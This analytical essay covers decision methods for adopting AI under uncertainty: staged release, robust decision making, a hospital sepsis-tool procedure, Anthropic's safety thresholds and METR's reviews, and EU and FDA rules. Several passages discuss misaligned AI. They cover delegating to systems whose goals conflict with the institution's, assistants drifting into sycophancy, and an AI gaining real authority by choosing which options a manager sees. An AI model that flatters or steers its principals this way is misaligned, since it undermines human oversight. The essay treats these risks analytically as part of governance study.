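Full release averages 50 whatever the value of d, so staged release has the higher expected value only if d is above 75%. Below that, the service would learn too little from the delay to justify it. Minimax regret favors staged release only if d is above 83%, and otherwise favors withholding. Both rules therefore favor staged release when the first stage works well, but if d is below 75%, expected value favors full release, the boldest option, while minimax regret favors withholding, the most cautious.

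A trial can miss a flaw whose effects take time to appear. If a screening tool overlooks slow-growing cancers, a three-month trial may show no errors because the patients haven't become ill yet. A longer trial would help, but if the tool is sound, other hospitals would have to wait longer to use it.

Harm can also stay hidden because nobody records it. Suppose the first hospitals follow up 80% of their patients and find that the tool harmed 2% of them. If nothing is known about the other 20%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.6% (0.8 × 2%), if none of them were harmed, to 21.6%, if all of them were. Dominitz and Manski stress that collecting more data in the same way doesn't solve this kind of problem. Ten times as many patients with the same rate of follow-up would leave the range just as wide. To narrow it, the service has to trace the missing patients or find a good reason to think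 they resemble the others.

Staged release has no advantage if the first step is irreversible. If a developer gives a model's weights to a small group and someone leaks them, the harm could be as great as if the developer had published them. The payoffs would then be 70 and −400 for staged release and 100 and −400 for full release, so staging would only add delay. A developer can still start small by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting a few customers use the model remotely.

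### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for finding conditions like these before committing to a plan. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in 2003. Planners ask under which conditions a plan would fail, rather than planning for the most likely future. The health service could use the method as follows.

1. It lists its possible plans and decides what would count as failure, such as an average loss of more than 100 units if the tool is flawed.
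2. It builds many scenarios by varying the things it is unsure about, including the harm a flaw would do, the chance of noticing it in time and the cost of delay. A computer works out the result of each plan in thousands of combinations.
3. It searches the results for what the failures have in common. With a potential harm of 400, staged release fails if the chance of noticing a flaw in time is below 83%. If the potential harm is 800, the chance has to be above 97%.
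4. It revises the plan and runs the scenarios again. Suppose the chance of noticing a flaw is really 70%, which makes the average loss with a flawed tool 148. Following patients for another six months might raise the chance to 95% and cost 5 units. The results would then be 65 with a sound tool and −63 with a flawed one, so the revised plan passes.
5. It chooses signposts, which are measurable signs that the revised plan is about to stop working. If the hospitals lose touch with more than 5% of their patients, for example, they may no longer notice a flaw in time, and the service should pause the expansion.

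People don't have to agree on probabilities before the third step. Those who disagree about the tool can still agree that the plan fails when follow-up is poor, and then discuss how to improve the plan. They still need judgement at the end, because any plan will fail in some conceivable scenario and they have to decide which failures are too far-fetched to plan for.

### Adaptive pathways

Adaptive pathways, which Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues described in 2013, extend this idea to a series of decisions. The planner maps possible measures, estimates the conditions under which each would stop being good enough, and marks which measures could replace it. Early choices should leave later options open.

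The Netherlands plans for rising seas in this way. The Dutch government decided to use pumps to keep the winter water level of the IJsselmeer, a large lake behind a sea dam, roughly the same until 2050, and kept open the option of letting the lake rise with the sea after that. It doesn't need to know now how fast the sea will rise this century, as long as it keeps measuring the rise and nobody builds anything that would rule out a higher lake.

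A signpost is useful only if it gives enough warning. Suppose a government needs a year to prepare hospitals for AI systems that can complete hacking tasks of a certain length. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every eight months, as the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in November 2025, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year. The government should therefore start preparing when systems reach about a third of the dangerous length. At the institute's later estimate of 4.7 months, the factor is 5.9, so the government should start at about a sixth. By the following spring, a signpost set in late 2025 using the earlier estimate would have given too little warning.

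Minimax regret can also lead people to abandon a plan they used it to choose. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) gives the example of a student who has two days before an exam. Under minimax regret, playing on the first day and studying on the second is better than playing on both. But on the second day, playing again is better under the same rule, whether the student has learned that the exam is hard or easy. A company could likewise set a sensible condition for stopping a release and then calculate, once that condition is met, that it should go ahead anyway. This is a reason to make such conditions binding in advance, while leaving the company able to respond to new information.

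### Proposals for AI in 2026

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, apply robust decision making to governments. They object to ranking risks by likelihood and preparing for those at the top of the list. Britain's risk register was right to list a pandemic as a serious risk, and pandemic influenza topped it from 2008 to 2020. But the country's preparations didn't allow for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

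Mengesha and colleagues instead ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. They cover loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they vary three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to get a wide range of scenarios. They then judge whether each government capability would help, whether officials could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it.

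In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 capabilities and concluded that governments would have to prepare 12 of them in advance. They compared several rules for setting priorities, including one that looks only at the worst scenarios. Most rules gave nearly the same ranking, with mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. If that holds up, a government could start on those two without first agreeing on the odds or on how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. Under that rule, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios.

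The pilot is too limited to settle any government's priorities, since the researchers made the ratings themselves and rated each capability at most twice. They acknowledge that leaving out probabilities doesn't make the method neutral, because a type of crisis that appears in more scenarios gets more weight. For example, terrorism featured in 12 of the 15 scenarios in an American planning exercise, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities. The method identifies what governments should be able to do, but not when to pay for it.

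Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes something closer to adaptive pathways for ministries, courts and regulators. Their rules should work whether AI progress slows, continues at its current pace or speeds up, and stricter controls should take effect automatically when certain capabilities or incidents appear. The measures are sensible, but Xavier has not tested the proposal, and there is no evidence yet that public bodies using them make better decisions about AI than those that don't.

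### Letting an AI system decide

An institution may also have to decide whether to delegate some decisions to an AI system. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian et al., 2025) models this choice as depending on how accurate the system's beliefs are, how closely its goals match the institution's, and what actions are open to it (its "reach"). The paper proves that being willing to delegate every decision requires near-perfect agreement on goals. Even if the goals are the same, this willingness requires the institution to defer completely to the system's expectations. Delegating one kind of decision can make sense with much less agreement.

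A simple example shows why. Suppose a right decision brings 10 units and a wrong one loses 10. A manager who is right 70% of the time averages 4. An AI system that is right 90% of the time averages 8, but in a share m of cases its goals conflict with the manager's and it loses 30. Delegating is better if

8(1 − m) − 30m > 4,

which means that m must be below about 10.5%. If the system can also sign contracts, and a conflict would then cost 300, m must be below 1.3%. The same system could be good enough to draw up staff rotas but not to negotiate with suppliers. The manager still has to estimate m, so this model doesn't remove the problem of unknown probabilities. It also assumes that the AI system maximises expected utility, which Herrmann and colleagues say rarely holds in practice.

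Delegation can also be partial. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) models an organisation that takes a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and that of an established process, and changes the weight as evidence comes in. The table shows the average yearly growth of a simulated investment portfolio across 500 runs.

| Quality of the AI | Established process alone | AI alone | Adjustable mix |
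|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fails partway | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The mix avoided the worst losses but lost much of the gain when the AI was good. Dixon also compared the method with five simpler ones, using a score that combines the value of the AI's advice with penalties for risk. Dixon's method scored highest in three of four settings. When the AI was persistently poor, a simple rule that quickly returned to the established process did slightly better. These results come from simulations, and the score rewards what Dixon's method is designed to maximise, so they don't show how well the method would work in a real organisation.

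In Dixon's model, a change in the AI's stated confidence doesn't change how much authority it gets unless something else changes too, such as its record or its recommendation. This would keep an organisation from giving a system more authority just because it states higher confidence. But it could mean ignoring useful information if the organisation's records show that the system's more confident answers are right more often.

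These models assume that the institution controls how much it delegates. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) draws on an older distinction in economics between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. An AI system that lists the options and describes their advantages can gain real authority even if a manager signs every decision. This risk is especially high for a manager who uses minimax regret, because adding one plan to the list could change the choice, as the vendor's plan did. The manager can check for this by removing each rejected option in turn and seeing whether the choice changes.

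## Decision procedures that keep uncertainty in view

A hospital that has chosen to release an AI tool in stages must still decide who will look for flaws, who may stop the expansion and what counts as a reason to stop. If it waits until something goes wrong, people who have already spent money on the tool and staked their reputations on it will make these decisions. Under the procedure in the table, the hospital makes them beforehand.

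| Step | Who acts | What they record | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | The doctor or manager who proposes the tool | The expected result, their confidence in it, and what would change it | Redefining success after seeing the results |
| Validate locally | Analysts who neither proposed nor sold the tool | Misses and false alarms among the hospital's own patients | Trusting figures from somewhere else |
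| Release in stages | A safety officer who can stop the release alone | Stopping conditions, dated before launch | Carrying on because of money already spent |
| Monitor and report | Ward staff and the safety office | Missed cases, false alarms, outages and software changes | Overlooking a decline after launch |
| Review | A named executive | The date on which approval expires | Relying on old evidence |
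| Switch off and compensate | The duty manager and the hospital's insurer | Results of shutdown drills, and who pays for harm | Being unable to undo a mistake |

### One hospital and a sepsis tool

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that alerts nurses to early signs of sepsis. The vendor says that the tool "detects sepsis early", which almost no result could contradict. The head of intensive care instead makes a claim that a trial could disprove: the tool will flag at least half of sepsis cases before staff have begun treatment, and at least one alert in ten will be correct. She writes that she is 70% confident in this claim and will withdraw her proposal to adopt the tool if it falls short on either measure in a local trial. After a few dozen such proposals, the hospital can score her stated confidence against the results, as forecasters do with weather predictions.

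The AI company Anthropic keeps a public record of this kind, *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal, from February 2026, was to get past the company's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to try. Anthropic set a target date of 1 January 2027 and a test of success, and gave its confidence as "moderate". It recorded success on 6 October. But "moderate" could mean 50% or 75%, so nobody can tell from such records whether the company's confidence is well calibrated.

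The hospital's analysts then run the tool for three months without showing anyone the alerts, as Mass General Brigham did. It flags 150 of 250 sepsis cases before treatment, or 60%. It raises alerts for 1,000 patients, so 15% of alerts are correct. With 250 cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 54% to 66%, which is above half. On the cancer wards, though, the tool flags only 14 of 40 cases, or 35%. The true rate there could be from 22% to 50%, so the hospital leaves those wards out of the launch and keeps running the tool on them silently.

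It starts with four wards that expect about 60 sepsis cases in six months. Before launch, the safety officer must decide how few detections would justify stopping. The table shows two possible rules.

| Rule | Chance of stopping if the tool still catches 60% | Chance of stopping if it now catches only 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if it flags fewer than 28 of 60 | 1% | 82% |
| Stop if it flags fewer than 33 of 60 | 18% | 99% |

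Neither rule is right for every tool. A hospital with a good manual routine to fall back on can tolerate mistakenly stopping a sound tool, and might choose the stricter rule. It is much easier to choose fairly before anyone knows whether the count will be 27 or 34. Sixty cases is also a long wait if something is badly wrong, so the officer also requires the release to pause at once if staff delay a patient's treatment because there was no alert.

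Monitoring gets harder once nurses act on the alerts, because a correct alert can look false if a nurse responds early and the patient never becomes seriously ill. The safety office therefore asks two doctors who can't see the alerts to review a random sample of patients each month, including patients who had no alerts. It also logs every software update, since a drop in performance right after an update is a good clue to the cause. It reports serious incidents to the vendor because the same flaw may affect other hospitals.

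Approval lasts a year, or until the vendor replaces the model, and then lapses unless a named executive renews it. Without an expiry date, the tool would stay on even if nobody reviewed it. But a lapse can also harm patients if a busy committee misses a meeting and a working tool is switched off, so the hospital allows a month's grace.

Every three months the duty manager switches the tool off for a night and nurses go back to checking patients by hand. The manager records how long the change took and whether anyone missed a case. The hospital has also agreed with its insurer and the vendor that it will compensate an injured patient before arguing about who was at fault. Angela Lipps had no such arrangement, and had to sue after losing her home. The hospital must also tell patients when the tool contributed to their injury, because they can't claim for a mistake they don't know about.

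### Blocking a decision while a premise is contested

The sepsis launch depends on premises that the silent trial did not test, such as nurses having time to answer about 11 alerts a day. Jain (2026), in *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking*, proposes software that would delay such a decision while anyone still disputes a premise that matters to it. Jain worries that AI assistants tend to agree with the people they work for, so a shaky assumption can become accepted as fact without anyone examining it.

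In Jain's scheme, every premise is marked as draft, contested, committed or rejected. A premise becomes committed only when the evidence for it meets a standard set by the human expert. The software blocks an action until all the premises it depends on are committed, unless the expert overrides the block and the software logs the risk. The language model can suggest changes to a premise's status, but a separate program checks them against the rules, so persuasive text alone can't make a premise committed.

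In Jain's example, a physics teacher plans to move a student on once the student gets 80% of his practice questions right. The student gets 85%, but he can't explain why forces come in equal and opposite pairs, or apply the idea to swimming. The plan depends on the premise that a high practice score means the student understands. The assistant marks this premise as contested and suggests a quick check, in which the student teaches the idea back and tries an unfamiliar kind of question. The student fails the check, and the teacher changes the lessons before moving him on.

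If the hospital's head nurse contested the premise about time, the assistant would suggest the smallest test that could settle it, perhaps two weeks of practice alerts on two wards. Jain wants the assistant to challenge a premise only when the answer could change the decision and is worth the interruption. If the hospital would hire another nurse either way, there's no reason to delay the launch for a test.

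A rule that every premise must pass can block good projects. Suppose a sound proposal has five premises, and each has an independent 10% chance of getting stuck in a groundless dispute. The chance that at least one gets stuck is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The override exists for such cases, but if staff use it every week, the rule no longer blocks much. The rule also favours what the institution already does. Going without the tool depends on the premise that staff catch sepsis in time by themselves, but nobody has to commit to that premise before carrying on as usual. A fairer version would list the premises for doing nothing beside those for acting.

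Jain predicts that such a system would help teams make equally good decisions faster, with fewer wrong acceptances and wrong overrides, but has not tested this.

### When tests cannot rule out a danger

The hospital can count missed sepsis cases, but an AI developer can't run a trial to see how many people would build a biological weapon with its model's help. Some developers therefore follow a different rule, adding safeguards unless their tests show that the danger is absent.

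Whether such a rule makes sense depends mostly on what the precaution costs. Suppose a disaster would do 100,000 units of harm, and safeguards that cost 10 units would prevent 80% of it. They are worth having if

p × 0.8 × 100,000 > 10,

which means that p, the chance of disaster without them, is above 1 in 8,000. If the developer's tests can only show that p is below 1 in 1,000, it should add the safeguards. Now suppose that the precaution is to withhold the model, which would prevent all the harm but give up 1,000 units of benefit. That is worthwhile only if p is above 1 in 100, so the same test result is now a good reason to release the model. "We cannot rule it out" can therefore justify a cheap safeguard without justifying a ban.

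The rule also needs to state how small a chance of harm the developer wants to rule out, and with what confidence. No finite set of tests can rule out every risk, so without these numbers the rule either applies to every model or applies whenever the developer feels uneasy.

Anthropic applied a rule of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 protections. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets the level of protection by how dangerous a model could be. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the level 3 measures make a model harder to use for catastrophic harm and its weights harder to steal. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports that the company had not found that Opus 4 passed the threshold for needing these measures, but could not rule it out. Jared Kaplan, the company's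 chief scientist, told TIME that somebody could try to make something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

Anthropic was more certain about the next level up. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* notes that the company had "ruled out" that Opus 4 needed level 4 protections. Of its two claims about the model, only the less certain one led to new safeguards.

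Anthropic's decision to use safeguards for Opus 4 would have been reasonable even if the model turned out to be no help to anyone seeking a weapon, because the company could still release the model with the safeguards in place. Anthropic had this option because it began work on the safeguards while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, still didn't need them. A developer that starts building safeguards only when it can no longer rule out the danger has to choose between a long delay and an unprotected release.

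Safeguards need monitoring as much as the model does. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier that it had not noticed at the time, and revised its assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Anyone who trusted the original assessment during those eleven months was too confident.

### Meeting a threshold on a forecast

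Anthropic's policy has another threshold, for AI that speeds up AI research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the company can meet it in two ways. It might have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or it might observe, or expect, its models making two years' normal progress in one year. In that case it must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the speedup, and likely that the trend would lead to still faster progress.

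On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before, it had written that it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was unsure. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

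Decision rules should let forecasts count, because a rule that waits for test results would always act late. Suppose a developer's pace doubles today, and it takes six months to train and test the models that reveal this. By then the developer has made a year's worth of progress at the old pace. Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in its own filings. In October it warned that it might not recognise an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

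Outsiders can hardly check a forecast. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. A forecast could also be too high or too low, and a company that didn't want to meet its threshold could predict slower progress. Counting both observed and expected progress solves part of this problem, because a company that forecasts too little progress still meets the threshold once its observed progress reaches it.

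### What METR found

Five days before that filing, METR, the nonprofit that ran the trials with programmers, had published two reports on the same question. It had worked with Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed staff. Its best guess was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the company's training compute, and thought that most of it probably came from AI's help with research.

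Its conclusions about what would happen next were less certain. It found no strong evidence of an obstacle that would stop progress over the following year, but its assessment of the possible obstacles had changed several times with new information. The record of a decision should include this kind of admission because it shows readers which conclusion is most likely to change.

The other report concerned what Anthropic had told the public in August. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models posed low catastrophic risks in mid-July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also thought the public document "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic had written that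 the available signs pointed to a factor of less than 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied a factor of 1.97.

"Less than 2" is a true description of 1.97, but a reader who saw only that phrase could reasonably have pictured 1.2. If the errors in an estimate of 1.97 are about equally likely to run either way, the chance that the real factor is above 2 is nearly even. Most of the researchers involved, at METR as well as at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by July. That view is consistent with a nearly even chance, because the policy also requires AI to be a substantial cause of the speed-up.

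METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier report, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. One weakness was a staff survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse. METR pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. The programmers who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down are an example of this difficulty.

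Readers can only partly check METR's November findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up.

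That could well be true, and publishing instructions for making the problem worse would be perverse. But it only justifies keeping the evidence from competitors. A government agency with a duty of secrecy could read the full report and say whether it agreed with METR. Without such a review, the public has only the judgement of one reviewer, whose access depends on the company's consent.

An institution that hires an outside reviewer should at least let the reviewer disclose whether the institution redacted anything and whether the findings depend on the missing material. METR had this right when it reviewed Anthropic's redactions for the November reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, but readers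 know this only because the reviewers could say so.

### Companies that set and judge their own thresholds

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends company thresholds as something like the first version of a product. The thresholds tend to be vague and thinly justified, but thorough methods for assessing AI's risks could take decades to mature, while a company can try a rough rule now and improve it. Karnofsky suggests that critics focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

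This is a fair defence of starting early. Anthropic's May 2025 safeguards exist because it had a rough rule and acted on it, though no law required it to. But revisions can also weaken a rule. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. According to Obsolete, by the release of Opus 4 it had described the abilities that would call for level 4, but not the detailed warning signs it had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to a 2024 revision.

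Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that the company dropped its promise to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe, and replaced it with published goals on which it grades its own progress. Kaplan's reason was that promises by one company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He has a point, since a pause by the most careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. But his argument is strongest when a pause would hurt the company most, which is also when outsiders would most want to rely on the promise.

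Anthropic acted after meeting its research threshold. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The company says the delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, but the count doesn't show how many were serious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times as long as the 14 days his company has adopted. He may expect every developer to wait that long only if the law requires it of all of them.

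*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation that requires risk assessments, testing and audits, puts evaluators inside the companies, and limits how fast AI may improve itself. Existing law requires less and still lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. California makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models asks signatories to define the level of risk they accept.

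Anthropic does have an internal check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its board. thezvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. As long as developers set their own thresholds, a hospital or ministry should treat a developer's statement that its model is below a threshold like a vendor's accuracy figure, as evidence from an interested party. The statement may be honest and still be based on measuring the wrong thing.

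### What European and American law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes several of the hospital's steps legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Such systems include software that public bodies use to decide who gets benefits, systems that triage emergency patients, and AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale. The supplier must manage the system's risks for as long as it is on the market, test it against measures chosen beforehand, and monitor it after sale. The supplier must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died, though most incidents with medical devices come under separate rules.

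The institution that uses the system must keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. If the institution has reason to think the system endangers people, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities.

The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to uses such as benefits from 2 August 2026, and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, at the latest. A hospital or benefits office therefore has to confirm the date for its system before assuming that its supplier has met any of these duties.

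Suppliers must also design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them, and the Act lists automation bias among the things an overseer must watch for. These requirements are sensible, but putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee a better decision. Jain cites a meta-analysis in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. The hospital therefore needs to measure how well its nurses do with the tool, as well as how the tool does without them.

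The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure for medical AI that changes after approval. A law passed in 2022 lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

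A company could, for example, plan to retrain its software every year on scans from new hospitals, and to release the new version only if it misses no more cancers than the old one, in both men and women, on a test set kept out of training. If the new version fails, patients keep the old one. The plan prevents the company from changing the software without evidence, and it keeps patients from being left with an outdated version while the regulator reviews a new application. However, it can cover only changes that somebody foresaw. It also applies only to software that the FDA regulates as a medical device, so a hospital can't assume that every prediction tool in its record system is updated under such a plan.

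### Reducing vulnerability instead of predicting probabilities

All these procedures involve some estimate of how likely a failure is. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026), a guide by researchers supported by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, puts less weight on such estimates. It advises governments to reduce vulnerabilities, limit how far harm can spread, and keep the ability to adapt. For instance, a government that knows AI can help with some hacking tasks, but doesn't know how many more attacks there will be, can still reduce the damage attacks do.

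Some simple algebra shows when this works. Suppose p is the chance of a failure, n is the number of hospitals it reaches and h is the harm at each one. The expected harm is

p × n × h.

Halving n halves the expected harm, for example by sending each software update to half the hospitals first and catching faults there. A measure that cuts h by a quarter, such as keeping a manual routine in practice, reduces expected harm by only a quarter. If the two measures cost the same and everything else stays equal, a government should buy the one that halves n first. This ranking doesn't depend on p, so people who disagree completely about p can agree on it.

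They still need a rough value of p to decide whether either measure is worth its cost, and to choose which dangers to guard against. Hacking and the failure of a diagnostic tool, for example, have different values of p, and money spent on stronger defences against hacking leaves less for better backups for the tool. The guide's approach works best for choosing among ways to limit the same failure, and for measures such as backups that help with many failures.

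### Whether the steps improve outcomes

There is little direct evidence that these procedures lead to better results when institutions adopt AI. Local validation gives a hospital better information, as it did at the University of Michigan with Epic's first sepsis model. But learning that a tool performs poorly helps patients only if the hospital then does something better.

Some evidence from other fields supports stating a claim in advance. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin looked at 55 large heart disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand, only 2 did. Other things also changed over those years, and treatments with a real benefit may have become harder to find. Still, the fall is about what one would expect if researchers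 had previously chosen the outcome that looked best.

Surgical checklists are a closer match to the hospital's procedure, and the evidence on them is mixed. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, which the province had required to report publicly whether they used one. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The first study had no control group, so it may have overstated the benefit. Checklists may also work better when surgical teams want them and use them to talk to each other than when teams have to report on them and just tick the boxes.

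For AI developers, the best evidence is a sequence of events in November 2026. METR reported a doubling on 5 November, Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met its threshold, and by the end of the month Anthropic had adopted a waiting period. The review may have prompted this response, but McCandlish had said on the day of METR's report that the company's own analysis was coming, so the company might have responded similarly without the review.

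A serious objection to these procedures is that they can turn into paperwork. Forms take time that staff could spend on patients, and a thick file can make an institution more certain than it should be. An institution can check for this by counting how often the procedure has changed a decision. Suppose a hospital has approved 40 tools in a row, and about one proposal in ten has a serious flaw. The chance that all 40 were sound is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%, so the unbroken run of approvals is much better evidence of a weak procedure than of good tools.

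The amount of procedure should also match the stakes. Software that drafts staff rotas may need only a one-sentence goal, a review date and a way to turn it off. A tool that decides who gets a hospital bed needs all six steps, because its mistakes are harder to see and to repair.

The hospital using the sepsis tool can also test its own monitoring. On the cancer wards, where the tool still runs but nobody acts on its alerts, an analyst could delete half the alerts for a month without telling the safety office. If the office notices within a few weeks, the monitoring works for faults of that size. If the office misses the drop, the hospital has found a flaw in its monitoring without harming a patient.
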